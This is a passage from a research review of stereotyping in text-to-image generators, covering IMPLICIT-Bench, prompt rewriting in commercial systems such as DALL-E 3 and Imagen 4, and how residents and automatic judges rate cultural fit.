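The default images were closer to the stereotyped images than to the others for 121 of the 135 groups. Japan was one of the 14 exceptions. For Egyptians, the difference was 0.959 − 0.937 = 0.022.

Jha and colleagues conclude that the pull is stronger for groups from the Global South. The first two columns don't show this for Egypt, because they differ more for the United States (by 0.040) than for Egypt. The conclusion seems to rest on the last column, where Egypt's score is much higher because the pictures of Egyptians stayed much alike whichever attribute the prompt added. In the paper's example, the images of a poor, a rich and an unspecified Bangladeshi person look very similar, while those of a poor and a rich Swiss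 person clearly differ.

Nobody checked whether each image contained the requested attribute, so the scores don't measure how often the model overrode a request. Two portraits can have similar embeddings even if only one shows a person wearing an expensive watch. Many of the prompts with non-stereotypical attributes also requested something unrelated to the stereotype rather than its opposite.

### Three prompts for one scene

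*IMPLICIT-Bench* supplies the comparison missing from these studies. Dai and colleagues wrote sets of three prompts, or triplets, that keep the scene fixed and change one attribute. One triplet reads:

- Neutral: "Eritrean people in a simple economic portrait."
- Stereotype: "Impoverished Eritrean people in a simple economic portrait."
- Anti-stereotype: "Wealthy Eritrean people in a simple economic portrait."

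Of the three prompts, the neutral one shows what the image generator produces by default. The other two are explicit requests, one agreeing with the stereotype and one contradicting it. The idea for this comparison comes from BBQ, a test in which text models answered questions more accurately when the correct answer agreed with a stereotype.

The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of paired sentences that people wrote to test language models. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, turned the pairs into 4,705 candidate triplets, and Qwen-Image made three images for every prompt, each from different starting noise. Two VLM judges, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, then scored how strongly each image showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. The researchers used the scores to work out which explicit request the neutral image resembled more:

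lean = |neutral − anti-stereotype| − |neutral − stereotype|

If the neutral image scores 4, the stereotype image 5 and the anti-stereotype image 1, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2. A positive number means the neutral image is closer to the stereotype. Dai and colleagues kept a triplet if its average lean was positive according to either judge, which left 1,831 triplets.

The benchmark concentrates on scenes where Qwen-Image already had a stereotyped default, so its percentages don't apply to prompts in general. Before selection, Qwen3-VL classified only about a third of the candidates as leaning towards the stereotype. Some scenes were selected by chance. When Qwen-Image redrew a sample of the scenes from new noise, 61.2% of the selected ones still leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones.

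Two models, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, labelled every image. Each model was given the image and the name of its main subject, but not the prompt, and chose which of the two attributes the image showed, or "neither". A request succeeded if the model chose the requested attribute. Qwen3-VL labelled 52.5% of the neutral images with the stereotype and 5.4% with the opposite attribute. GPT-5.4 answered "neither" more often, and its figures were 37.0% and 3.5%. The two models chose opposite attributes for only 0.8% of images.

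### Results by strength of default

Dai and colleagues grouped the scenes by how many of the three neutral images showed the stereotype. The table gives Qwen3-VL's labels for Qwen-Image. The fourth column is the second minus the third, in percentage points.

| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Agreeing requests that succeeded | Contradicting requests that succeeded | Gap | Contradicting requests that produced the stereotype |
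|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (667 scenes) | 37.7% | 38.9% | −1.2 | 2.8% |
| One or two (398) | 80.9% | 53.3% | 27.6 | 12.4% |
| All three (765) | 97.3% | 53.5% | 43.8 | 31.0% |
| All scenes | 72.0% | 48.1% | 23.9 | 16.7% |

In the strongest group, 97.3% of images show what was requested when the request agrees with the stereotype, compared with 53.5% when it contradicts the stereotype, a gap of 43.8 points. Of the 2,295 images for requests that contradict the stereotype, about 1,228 show what was requested, 711 show the stereotype and 356 show neither. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man every time.

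Requests that contradicted the stereotype succeeded about 53% of the time, whether one, two or all three neutral images showed the stereotype. When only one or two did, most of the failed images showed neither the stereotype nor the requested attribute, but when all three did, two-thirds of the failed images showed the stereotype.

The gap widened only because requests that agreed with the stereotype succeeded more often, which was nearly inevitable. If all three neutral images show a man, the model can evidently draw a man in that scene and the judge can recognise him, so asking for a man will almost always work. Those images don't show whether the model can draw a woman there or whether the judge would recognise her. Some of the 43.8 points could therefore come from attributes that are harder to draw or recognise, rather than from the stereotype overriding the request.

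The 31.0% is the more useful figure for overrides, because these images show the attribute that the prompt asked to replace. Many of the attributes are also ordinary ones that Qwen-Image can draw elsewhere. In scenes that contrast men and women, for instance, both requests succeeded from the same starting noise 53% of the time. One could confirm an override in a particular scene by checking whether a contradicting request failed from one starting noise and succeeded from another. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but the researchers have released the images and scores.

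The result doesn't depend on one judge. When GPT-5.4 grouped the scenes and labelled the images, requests in the strongest group succeeded 97.0% of the time if they agreed with the stereotype and 59.4% if they contradicted it, and 22.6% of the contradicting requests produced the stereotype. When Qwen3-VL grouped the scenes and GPT-5.4 labelled the images, the success rates were lower (79.7% and 47.1%), but the gap was still 32.6 points. The researchers also grouped 300 of the selected scenes by their original neutral images and made new images for the explicit requests, which gave a gap of 45.7 points in the strongest group.

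Judges can still make the same mistake. Dai and colleagues had 12 volunteers score images of 100 scenes for stereotyping. One prompt asked for a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall, and the image did show a woman. The volunteers gave it an average of 0.42 out of 5, but the two judges used for selection both gave it 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as a sign of masculinity. This happened in the scoring task, but if judges made a similar mistake when choosing between two attributes, a successful request would be counted as a failure.

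### The same test on Stable Diffusion 3

Dai and colleagues selected the scenes using Qwen-Image's output, so the gap might have been specific to that model. They repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 3, grouping the scenes by its own neutral images. Requests that agreed with the stereotype succeeded 61.6% of the time overall, compared with 33.0% for requests that contradicted it.

In the 614 scenes with the strongest default, Stable Diffusion 3 fulfilled 96.4% of the requests that agreed with the stereotype and 37.8% of those that contradicted it, a gap of 58.6 points. It produced the stereotype for 47.6% of the contradicting requests, more often than it produced the requested content. In scenes without a default, it fulfilled about 27% of each kind of request and produced the stereotype for only 4.1% of the contradicting ones.

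The success rate of contradicting requests again hardly changed between the weaker and stronger defaults (37.2% and 37.8%). Grouping the scenes by Qwen-Image's defaults instead still left Stable Diffusion 3 with a gap of about 49 points in the strongest group, so the two models evidently share many of the same stereotypes.

Neither test shows that a strong default causes contradicting requests to fail, because the researchers measured the strength of each default but did not change it. Scenes with strong defaults may differ from the others in ways that also affect the results of explicit requests. In the experiment with coloured digits, by contrast, Roos and colleagues set how often each digit and colour appeared together in training.

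The wording of the prompts is one such difference. A language model checked the neutral prompts of 300 candidate triplets and judged only 37% of them free of hints about either attribute. The Eritrean triplet asks for a "simple" portrait, which suits poverty better than wealth. A request for wealthy Eritreans therefore conflicts with the rest of the prompt as well as with any association the generator has learned. Shorter prompts such as "a photo of a mover" contained a hint only 2% of the time, but they also produced different defaults, so they can't simply replace the scene prompts.

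### Countries, dates and newer systems

Triplets like the Eritrean one are the closest to this report's subject because they combine a named people with a request that contradicts the stereotype of that people. The benchmark puts the Eritrean triplet in its race category, along with many triplets that have nothing to do with a country, and the paper gives no separate success rates for triplets that name a country.

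Another 35 triplets are labelled "nationality", but in the published example nationality is the attribute that changes. The example shows a person beside a bowl of spaghetti, and the explicit prompts specify an Italian and an American. These triplets provide little information, as the low success rates for nationality in the first section suggested. An Italian beside a bowl of spaghetti may look exactly like an American beside one, so it is unsurprising that the judges answered "neither" for 86% and 93% of the neutral images. Socioeconomic status, disability and sexual orientation were also hard to identify in the images. Leaving out all four categories barely changed the main result for Qwen-Image, with success rates of 97.3% and 54.2% in the strongest group.

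None of the triplets tests a date or a photographic style, although the design would suit both. The neutral prompt could be "a photograph of a street in the 1930s", with "black-and-white photograph" and "colour photograph" as the explicit requests. A judge should find colour much easier to recognise than nationality. Running all three prompts with Egypt, with Italy and with no country named would show whether the country changes the gap.

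The study tested its two most recent systems, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, only on the neutral prompts. On the stereotype scale from 0 to 5, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, slightly above Qwen-Image (3.39) and Stable Diffusion 3 (3.22). Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, but it returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of the prompts about race, so its average covers a different set of scenes.

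These scores show that newer systems still have stereotyped defaults in scenes chosen because Qwen-Image had them, but not whether the systems fail when a user asks for the opposite. GPT Image 2's images matched 99.6% of the neutral prompts, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image and 77.9% for Stable Diffusion 3. A system that follows neutral prompts so reliably may also follow contradicting ones better, which would narrow the gap between agreeing and contradicting requests even if its default were equally strong.

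### Rewriting and steering

Dai and colleagues also tried to weaken Qwen-Image's defaults on the neutral prompts, without retraining the model. In prompt rewriting, a language model edits the prompt to make the image less stereotyped. In embedding steering, the program leaves the words alone and shifts the embeddings that the image network receives:

steered embedding = neutral embedding + *α* × (anti-stereotype embedding − stereotype embedding)

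Suppose one number in an embedding is 0.20 for the neutral prompt, 0.50 for "woman" and 0.30 for "man". With *α* = 2, as in the main experiment, steering changes the neutral prompt's number to 0.20 + 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.60.

A method could reduce stereotyping simply by drawing a different scene, so the score also depends on whether the image still matches the neutral prompt. An image that doesn't match scores 0. Any other image scores 100 × (1 − *b*/5), where *b* is its stereotype rating from 0 to 5. For example, a matching image rated 2 scores 60.

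The researchers varied the information about the stereotype that they gave the methods. They supplied the correct stereotype for the prompt, had a program search the benchmark's list of stereotypes for the closest match, or, for rewriting only, supplied no stereotype. In a further test, they removed the correct stereotype from the list before the search. The unmodified model averaged 27.4.

| Information about the stereotype | Rewriting | Steering with the two attributes | Steering with the two explicit prompts |
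|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | – | – |
| Closest match in the list | 30.3 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Closest match, correct one removed | 26.2 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| Correct stereotype | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.9 |

The rewriter and steering both helped most when they were given the correct stereotype. For "a mover helping with relocation", the rewriter without the stereotype added work clothes and the word "professional", neither of which makes the image more likely to show a woman. When given the stereotype, it added "regardless of gender". Steering needs the stereotype even more directly, because its formula requires two contrasting texts to produce a direction.

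The search found the correct stereotype for only 40% of prompts. When the correct stereotype was removed, the search often found one with a similar subject but the wrong contrast. For a long-serving army commander, it returned a contrast between smart and scruffy dress instead of the relevant one between intimidating and kind. Using that contrast would change the commander's uniform but not their manner. For the same reason, steering a picture of Cairo away from camels would do little to stop the picture from turning sepia.

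Steering more strongly away from the stereotype can also produce images that no longer show the requested scene. In another version of steering, a language model wrote a full stereotyped prompt and its opposite, and the program used the difference between them to steer the image. Even with the correct stereotype, only 23% of the images still matched the neutral prompt, and the average score fell to 14.8.

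The gains are less certain than they appear in the table, because Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the images. Dai and colleagues used another model, InternVL3, to rescore images of 297 scenes made with the correct stereotype. The new scores also showed less stereotyping, but no significant improvement in the combined score. InternVL3's scores matched the human volunteers' less closely than Qwen3-VL's did (a correlation of 0.46 against 0.76), so this result weakens the finding but does not refute it.

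The researchers did not try either method on the contradicting requests that had failed. Those prompts already state what the user wants, so a system only needs to identify the association that conflicts with it. Huberman and colleagues' method starts with this step, using a language model to look for conflicts within the prompt. It needs no list of stereotypes, but the language model must still detect that "Cairo" and "office" might conflict in an image model.

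## Stereotypes added when a system rewrites the prompt

Dai and colleagues rewrote prompts to weaken stereotypes, but rewriting can also add them. Many commercial systems already rewrite the prompts they receive, mainly to get more detailed pictures, and the new text can contain a stereotype the user didn't ask for. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide to the rewriting in DALL-E 3, gives a harmless example in which a language model expands the prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" by adding a sunset, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and the snow-covered peak of Mount Rainier. DALL-E 3's rewriting has also added a stereotype, putting pyramids behind a person exercising in Egypt.

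### Who rewrites prompts, and who can see the result

Prompt revision adds detail and sometimes translates the user's words. Microsoft says it revises prompts for better quality, safety and more diverse images. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* recommends rewriting prompts because the extra detail improves the picture, and OpenAI tells developers that a language model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance".

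Developers who connect their own software to these systems can usually read the rewritten prompt, but website users usually can't. Nobody could switch off the rewriting in DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's service. Google turned rewriting on by default for Imagen 4 but let developers switch it off. It returned the rewritten text only for prompts shorter than 30 words.

Hidden rewriting hinders users who know exactly what picture they want. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to one of three systems and asked them to reproduce a target picture. DALL-E 3's images were closer to the target than DALL-E 2's, by an average of 0.0164 in CLIP embedding similarity. When GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts for DALL-E 3, that advantage fell by 58%, to 0.0069. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly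 changed the meaning. The true loss may be larger, because the researchers could only reduce the rewriting in the comparison group, not stop it. The experiment did not examine how rewriting changes requested countries or periods.

### The same scene in 31 settings

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied what rewriting adds to prompts about different places. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 short English prompts such as "a living room", 20 for each of 14 topics, including housing, work, politics and religion. The researchers then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language spoken there, for example "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They did this for 31 pairings of language and place, which brings the total to 8,960 prompts, including the 280 originals. Some countries appear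 in more than one language, such as Switzerland in German, French and Italian.

The researchers collected rewritten prompts and images from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. For GPT-Image-1.5, they could choose which language model rewrote the prompts, and they used a small one, GPT-5.4-nano, to save money.

Their first score, contextual markedness, measures how much the rewritten prompt changes when the user names a place:

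markedness = 1 − cos(rewritten prompt without a place, rewritten prompt with the place)

The cosine similarity is between the embeddings of the two texts. Suppose the rewritten "living room" has the embedding (1, 0), the American version (4, 3) and the Finnish version (3, 4). The cosine similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the American version has a markedness of 0.2 and the Finnish one 0.4.

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35) and then Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa had averages nearly as high. The American result matches Seo and colleagues' finding that images of the United States closely resembled images for prompts that named no country.

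A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland should differ from one in Texas. The score reflects language as well as place, because the prompts without a place were all in English. But language can't fully explain the high scores, as Germany scored low with prompts in German. Chance also adds to the score, because rewriting the same prompt twice gives two different texts. The paper gives no score for such a pair, so it is unclear how far even the American score is above what chance alone would produce.

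### Snow and chalets for every topic

The second score, cultural flattening, measures whether the rewriter adds the same few words whatever the topic. A program listed the words that the rewriter had added for each setting, leaving out the names of countries and cities. It then identified distinctive words, meaning those the rewriter added often for one setting but seldom for others. The score averages two shares:

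flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the setting's ten most distinctive words. If a rewriter adds 2,000 different words for a country and 360 are distinctive, prevalence is 0.18. If at least one of the top ten appears in 238 of the 280 prompts, spread is 0.85. The flattening score is (0.18 + 0.85) / 2, or about 0.52.

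Real scores were similar for the Swiss and Nordic settings. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system, and Finland with prompts in Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5. Only 15% to 22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive in these settings, but the top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. Switzerland's included "alps", "chalet" and "snow". Finland's included "snow", "pine" and "birch", which the rewriters added even to prompts about advertising, politics and family life. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

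Urman and colleagues define flattening as a combination of high prevalence and high spread, and they score it with an ordinary average of the two. This average does not penalise an imbalance between them, although they say they chose it for that purpose. Shares of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same score, 0.5, as two shares of 0.5. Switzerland and Finland therefore rank high because of spread alone. Spread is probably the more useful figure for a user, but it does not mean that 96% of the prompts mention snow, since the top ten words also include milder ones such as "lake" and "northern".

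DALL-E 3's rewriter placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. In GPT-Image-1.5, the prompt "A lawyer in Finland" gained snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif. Alsudais found a similar addition, the word "traditional", in many of DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts.

The rewrite also turned the Finnish lawyer into "a stylized illustration" in a "modern digital art style". The original prompt didn't specify a style, so this was a default. If a rewriter did the same to a request for a photograph, it would override the requested style before the image model ran, but the study doesn't test this.

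### Pharaonic words for present-day Egypt

The table gives the ten most distinctive words that each system added to prompts about Egypt, in order.

| System | Words added |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya, sandy, spice, sand, dune, papyrus |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque, galabeya, pharaonic, calligraphy, ancient, geometric |
| Imagen 4 | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas, sand, felucca, mashrabiya, galabiya, desert |

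Urman and colleagues conclude that the rewriting reduces contemporary Egypt to the Egypt of the pharaohs. This is the study's clearest case of a changed era, because someone who asks for an everyday scene presumably means the present. But the table only partly supports their conclusion. "Pyramid" comes first in every system, and "sphinx", "papyrus" and "pharaonic" each appear in one. Many of the other words, though a narrow and rather touristic selection, describe things found in Egypt today, such as the galabeya (a loose robe), koshary (a popular dish) and feluccas (sailing boats).

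The published example is also mixed. For "a person doing sports in Egypt", DALL-E 3's rewriter described someone in light fitness clothes running along the Nile in Cairo, with "the historic pyramids" in the background. The runner is modern, the pyramids still exist, and the prompt gave no date, so the rewriter didn't override anything the user requested.

Rewriters also added words from earlier periods to prompts for countries other than Egypt. Imagen 4's rewriter favoured "soviet" for Russia and Ukraine and "communist" for Romania. "Victorian" was distinctive for the United Kingdom in two systems, although many British people do live in Victorian houses.

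### Original and rewritten prompts in the same image models

An image model might draw pyramids even if the rewriter doesn't add them to the prompt. Across the three systems, on average only 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in descriptions of the images were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. Even that overlap doesn't prove that the rewritten prompts caused the imagery.

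Urman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two open models that don't rewrite prompts, FLUX.2-dev and SDXL Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Each model generated images from both the original prompt and the version rewritten for GPT-Image-1.5, with all other settings the same. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, then described every image, and the researchers counted the words in its descriptions. They used only the English prompts for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, which gave about 270 pairs of images per country.

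The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contained a word. A dash means that the researchers reported no significant change.

| Country | Word | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | jack (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 39.8 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| UK | decker (as in double-decker) | 5.5 | 16.1 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Australia | desert | 0.0 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
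| India | kurta | 7.8 | 16.7 | – | – |
| US | suburban | 1.8 | 12.9 | – | – |

Rewriting the prompt clearly caused some of the national imagery. It also added rain to FLUX.2's pictures of the United Kingdom, where the share of descriptions mentioning rain rose from zero to 8.8%. In each model, 13 words became significantly more common after rewriting, and only one or two became less common.

The researchers also list words that were distinctive, meaning among a country's top 20 words, only with the rewritten prompts. These include "outback" and "kangaroo" for Australia, "pub" and "cobblestone" for the United Kingdom, and "marigold" and "taj" for India. They could still have appeared occasionally with the original prompts. Of these six, only "cobblestone" became significantly more common on its own, so the evidence is weaker for kangaroos than for flags, buses and deserts.

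India was a partial exception. Even without rewriting, FLUX.2 produced enough bindis, dhotis and curry for those words to be distinctive. Rewriting added different markers, including marigolds and rangoli, patterns made on floors with coloured powder. In SDXL's images of India, markedness didn't change significantly (0.775 before rewriting and 0.780 after). It rose significantly for the other three countries in SDXL and for all four in FLUX.2. Without the rewriter, pictures of Britain would probably have fewer double-decker buses, but pictures of India would still be stereotyped.

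Average flattening also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2. These figures are hard to interpret and are weaker evidence than the word counts, because some of the country scores behind them exceed 1 (the United Kingdom's was 1.29 in FLUX.2), which is impossible for an average of two shares.

The test doesn't separate the effect of stereotyped details from the effect of adding any details at all. A rewritten prompt is longer and adds more things to the picture, some of which will naturally be associated with the country. A third version of the prompt, with neutral details about light, furniture and posture, would show how much of the change comes from the rewriter's choice of details. A larger language model than GPT-5.4-nano might also choose better details.

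Outside the four English-speaking countries, the only causal evidence is a case study of Switzerland. The researchers compared three versions of each prompt: a translation into German, French or Italian, the English prompt with "in Switzerland" added, and a rewrite of that English prompt. Rewriting introduced words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue", while translation mostly affected words with no cultural meaning, such as "billboard". There was no such test for Egypt, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew stone houses there without a rewriter, so the rewriter and the image model may well both contribute to the pyramids.

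### When a correction for diversity contradicts the date

Rewriting a prompt can also make an image less faithful to the requested period. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Images of the soldiers and of a Black George Washington went viral, Fortune (2024) reports, and chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable". The Verge's report (linked from downes.ca) noted that all-white results for "a 1943 German soldier" would make historical sense, while "an American woman" could describe people of many backgrounds.

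After Google paused Gemini's images of people, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Here a deliberate correction, rather than an association learned from training data as with the pyramids, outweighed the period in the prompt. Raghavan didn't specify whether the correction worked by rewriting prompts, so the episode is only indirect evidence about prompt revision.

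The mechanism is easier to see in DALL-E 3. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked it for "a group of rich people", and the rewritten prompt began with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people". Slightly fewer than half of 20 such images showed some diversity. When they asked for just "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity and the pictures generally lacked it. The addition seemed to depend on the words "a group of", which have nothing to do with whether diversity suits the scene. A trigger like that could also add diversity to a request for a group of soldiers in 1943.

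In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how such additions affect historical accuracy. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of people who took part in real events, with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups" in the prompt. A program classified the faces into seven racial categories, and the researchers counted how many categories each image correctly included or left out. If everyone at an event was White and the image shows White, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven categories are correct, or 71%.

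The phrase reduced this accuracy from 64.9% to 56.6% in DALL-E 3 and from 63.7% to 58.6% in Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 3's drop may understate the problem, because its own rewriter could already have been adding diversity to the unmodified prompts. When a language model looked up the participants on Wikipedia and added the facts to the prompt, DALL-E 3's accuracy rose to 68.6%, above the starting point. A rewriter can therefore make an image more faithful to a period if it adds the right information.

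Another safeguard is to add only details the user left out. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), GPT-4 checks a prompt for a country, nationality, race or gender, and inserts a random race or gender only where the user hasn't specified one. If the prompt asks for a German soldier in 1943, the word "German" should stop GPT-4 from adding a random race. But the check doesn't cover dates, so GPT-4 could still make the soldier a woman.

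Rewriting prompts can still be useful despite these failures. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, found that it made the output of three open image models more varied and less biased. When the original prompt was elaborate, the results sometimes departed from the user's intention, and a prompt that specifies a place, a date and a style may be elaborate enough for this to happen.

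### Which stage is to blame

An image model can follow a rewritten prompt perfectly and still produce a picture the user didn't want. Once the rewriter has put pyramids behind the Egyptian runner, the image model would be wrong to leave them out, even though the user might prefer the picture without them. Better image models could make the problem worse, because they reproduce more of what the rewriter adds. Consistent with this, rewriting raised the frequency of the Union Jack by 28 percentage points in FLUX.2, the newer model, and by 16 in SDXL, although the two models differ in many other ways.

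In other cases the rewriter adds only part of the stereotype, or none of it. Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times. In the rewritten prompt they give as an example, the rewriter added a tailored suit and a city office. Every image showed someone who appeared to be young, white and male, and those features came from the image model, because none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age.

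The images in GeoDiv and HistVis came from open models that received the researchers' own prompts, so a hidden rewriter can't have added their stereotypes. Magrill and colleagues tested commercial systems, including DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3, which rewrote prompts by default. Some of the wrong columns and capitals in those images may have come from errors in the rewritten prompts.

The most direct test would run the same Egyptian prompts through one commercial system with rewriting on and off. Google's Imagen 4 had a setting that allowed this, but Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gave 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models. For the other two systems in WORLDVIEW, OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave a shutdown date of 12 May 2026 for DALL-E 3, and its list of upcoming deprecations gave 1 December 2026 for GPT-Image-1.5. OpenAI's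 newer image tool still rewrites prompts automatically, but it returns the new text to developers, so they can at least check whether the rewritten version of "a colour photograph of an office in Cairo in 1975" keeps the office, the date and the colour.

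## How people and automatic scorers judge whether the request was met

Developers who can read a rewritten prompt still have to judge the resulting image. People who live in the requested country can often spot mistakes that an outsider would miss, so several research groups have asked residents to rate generated images.

### Ratings by residents

Basu, Babu and Pruthi recruited 540 people in 27 countries for *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023). Each person saw 80 images that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had made of ten common subjects, such as a house, a kitchen and a wedding. Half the images came from prompts that named the person's country. The participants scored how well each image reflected their own surroundings, from 1 to 5.

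Naming the country raised the average score from 2.39 to 3.49. The United States gained least (3.35 to 3.54), which fits the American default that later studies found, while Greece rose from 1.94 to 3.43. Both models are now long out of date. The prompts that named a country also added the word "typical", as in a typical house or kitchen, so the country's name may not account for the whole gain. One of the ten subjects was a flag, which a model can hardly get right unless the prompt names the country. Nobody in Egypt took part, and South Africa was the only African country with enough participants.

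In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) also asked raters to explain their scores. They made 312 images with Gemini, three for each of 13 prompts in eight countries. A researcher from each country and about two other people rated that country's images. The raters saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and found about half of those demeaning.

Ugandan raters reported rural scenes and poor people even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One remarked that a house in 2025 doesn't have to be a thatched hut. A rural scene contradicts a request for a city, so the problem goes beyond how the generator fills in details the prompt left open. But the main results group the scores by country and theme, not by city, and the researchers didn't test whether other wording would produce a modern Kampala.

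Raters from the same country often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, averaged 0.53 in the Pakistani group but −0.06 in the Nigerian one. For a picture of a Swiss person in lederhosen, which are Bavarian, two French-speaking Swiss raters gave 4 and 5 out of 5 for coherence, while the German-speaking rater gave 1.

Some of this disagreement comes from the questions raters are asked. In *Jury Duty* (2026), people from different cultures largely agreed on what generated images depicted, but their evaluations of the images were slightly negatively correlated (−0.12). Raters are therefore more likely to agree on whether a picture of Kampala contains a thatched hut than on whether the picture is demeaning.

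### Stated and implied expectations

*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, covers Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. GPT-4o wrote prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals, and people from each country approved 983 of them. Four models (GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev) produced 3,637 images.

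Three people who grew up in the country rated each image's fit to the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. If they gave less than 1, they marked whether the image missed an explicit expectation (stated in the prompt), an implicit one (following from the culture), or both. If the prompt asks for a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, the couple is an explicit expectation and the sacred fire is an implicit one.

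The raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Nayak and colleagues report that 68% of those ratings involved an explicit expectation and 49% an implicit one. The two figures add up to more than 100% because some ratings involved both.

| What the image missed | Share of ratings below 1 | Per 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit expectations only | 50.3% | 221 |
| Implicit expectations only | 31.2% | 137 |
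| Both | 17.9% | 79 |
| Unclassified remainder | 0.6% | 3 |

Explicit failures therefore account for 221 + 79 = 300 of every 1,000 ratings, or 30%. That is still a lot, but much less than a reader might first infer from the 68%.

The 30% also includes failures that weren't overrides. The words raters most often marked as badly depicted included "Iranian", "Brazilian" and "Japanese", usually because the image lacked something specific to the country or the raters couldn't relate to it. An image could therefore fail by looking too generic, the opposite of the pyramids problem. Other failures look like gaps in the model's knowledge. One prompt asked for children floating a Marzanna, a straw doll that represents winter, down a Polish river, and four further attempts all left out the doll.

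GPT-Image had the highest average score for fit to the prompt, at 0.85, and FLUX.1-dev the lowest, at 0.63. Raters flagged stereotypes in 10% to 16% of images, depending on the model. They also gave each image an overall score. This score correlated strongly with fit (0.68) but only weakly with the presence of a stereotype (−0.21), so a model could improve it considerably without becoming less stereotyped.

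### How well automatic scorers match people

Nayak and colleagues also compared automatic scorers with the human raters. UnifiedReward, a model trained on human preferences, had the highest rank correlation with their ratings of fit, at 0.31. VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o to score an image and explain the score, reached 0.30. The raters' correlation with one another was 0.38, so no scorer could be expected to do much better than that.

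VIEScore's explanations were less convincing. Four language models compared them with the raters' reasons and rated the match 2.19 out of 5 on average. A scorer that gives the right score for the wrong reason is little help in identifying which request failed.

Automatic scorers do better on more general tasks. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM judge's ratings of prompt relevance correlated with people's ratings at 0.70, about as strongly as people's ratings correlated with each other. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that CLIP scores matched people's judgements of whether the requested object was present, wherever the raters lived.

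CLIP did much worse when Basu and colleagues compared its choices with residents' judgments of which of two images was more representative. They matched only 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. But when residents preferred DALL-E 2's images from prompts that named the country to those from prompts that didn't, CLIP's choices matched theirs in 98.7% of cases. CLIP could apparently detect that an image looked Greek, for example, but not how closely it resembled the Greece that residents knew.

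Using several VLM judges doesn't necessarily help, because a vote among them can repeat a mistake they share. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked three judges which of two images showed stronger evidence of a value. The judges agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), but the best judge agreed with the human majority at only 0.30. Dai and colleagues report that even on the plainer contrasts in IMPLICIT-Bench, the two judges that scored stereotyping reversed the human ordering of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped images in 12 and 16 of 100 scenes.

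### Why a scorer can share the generator's associations

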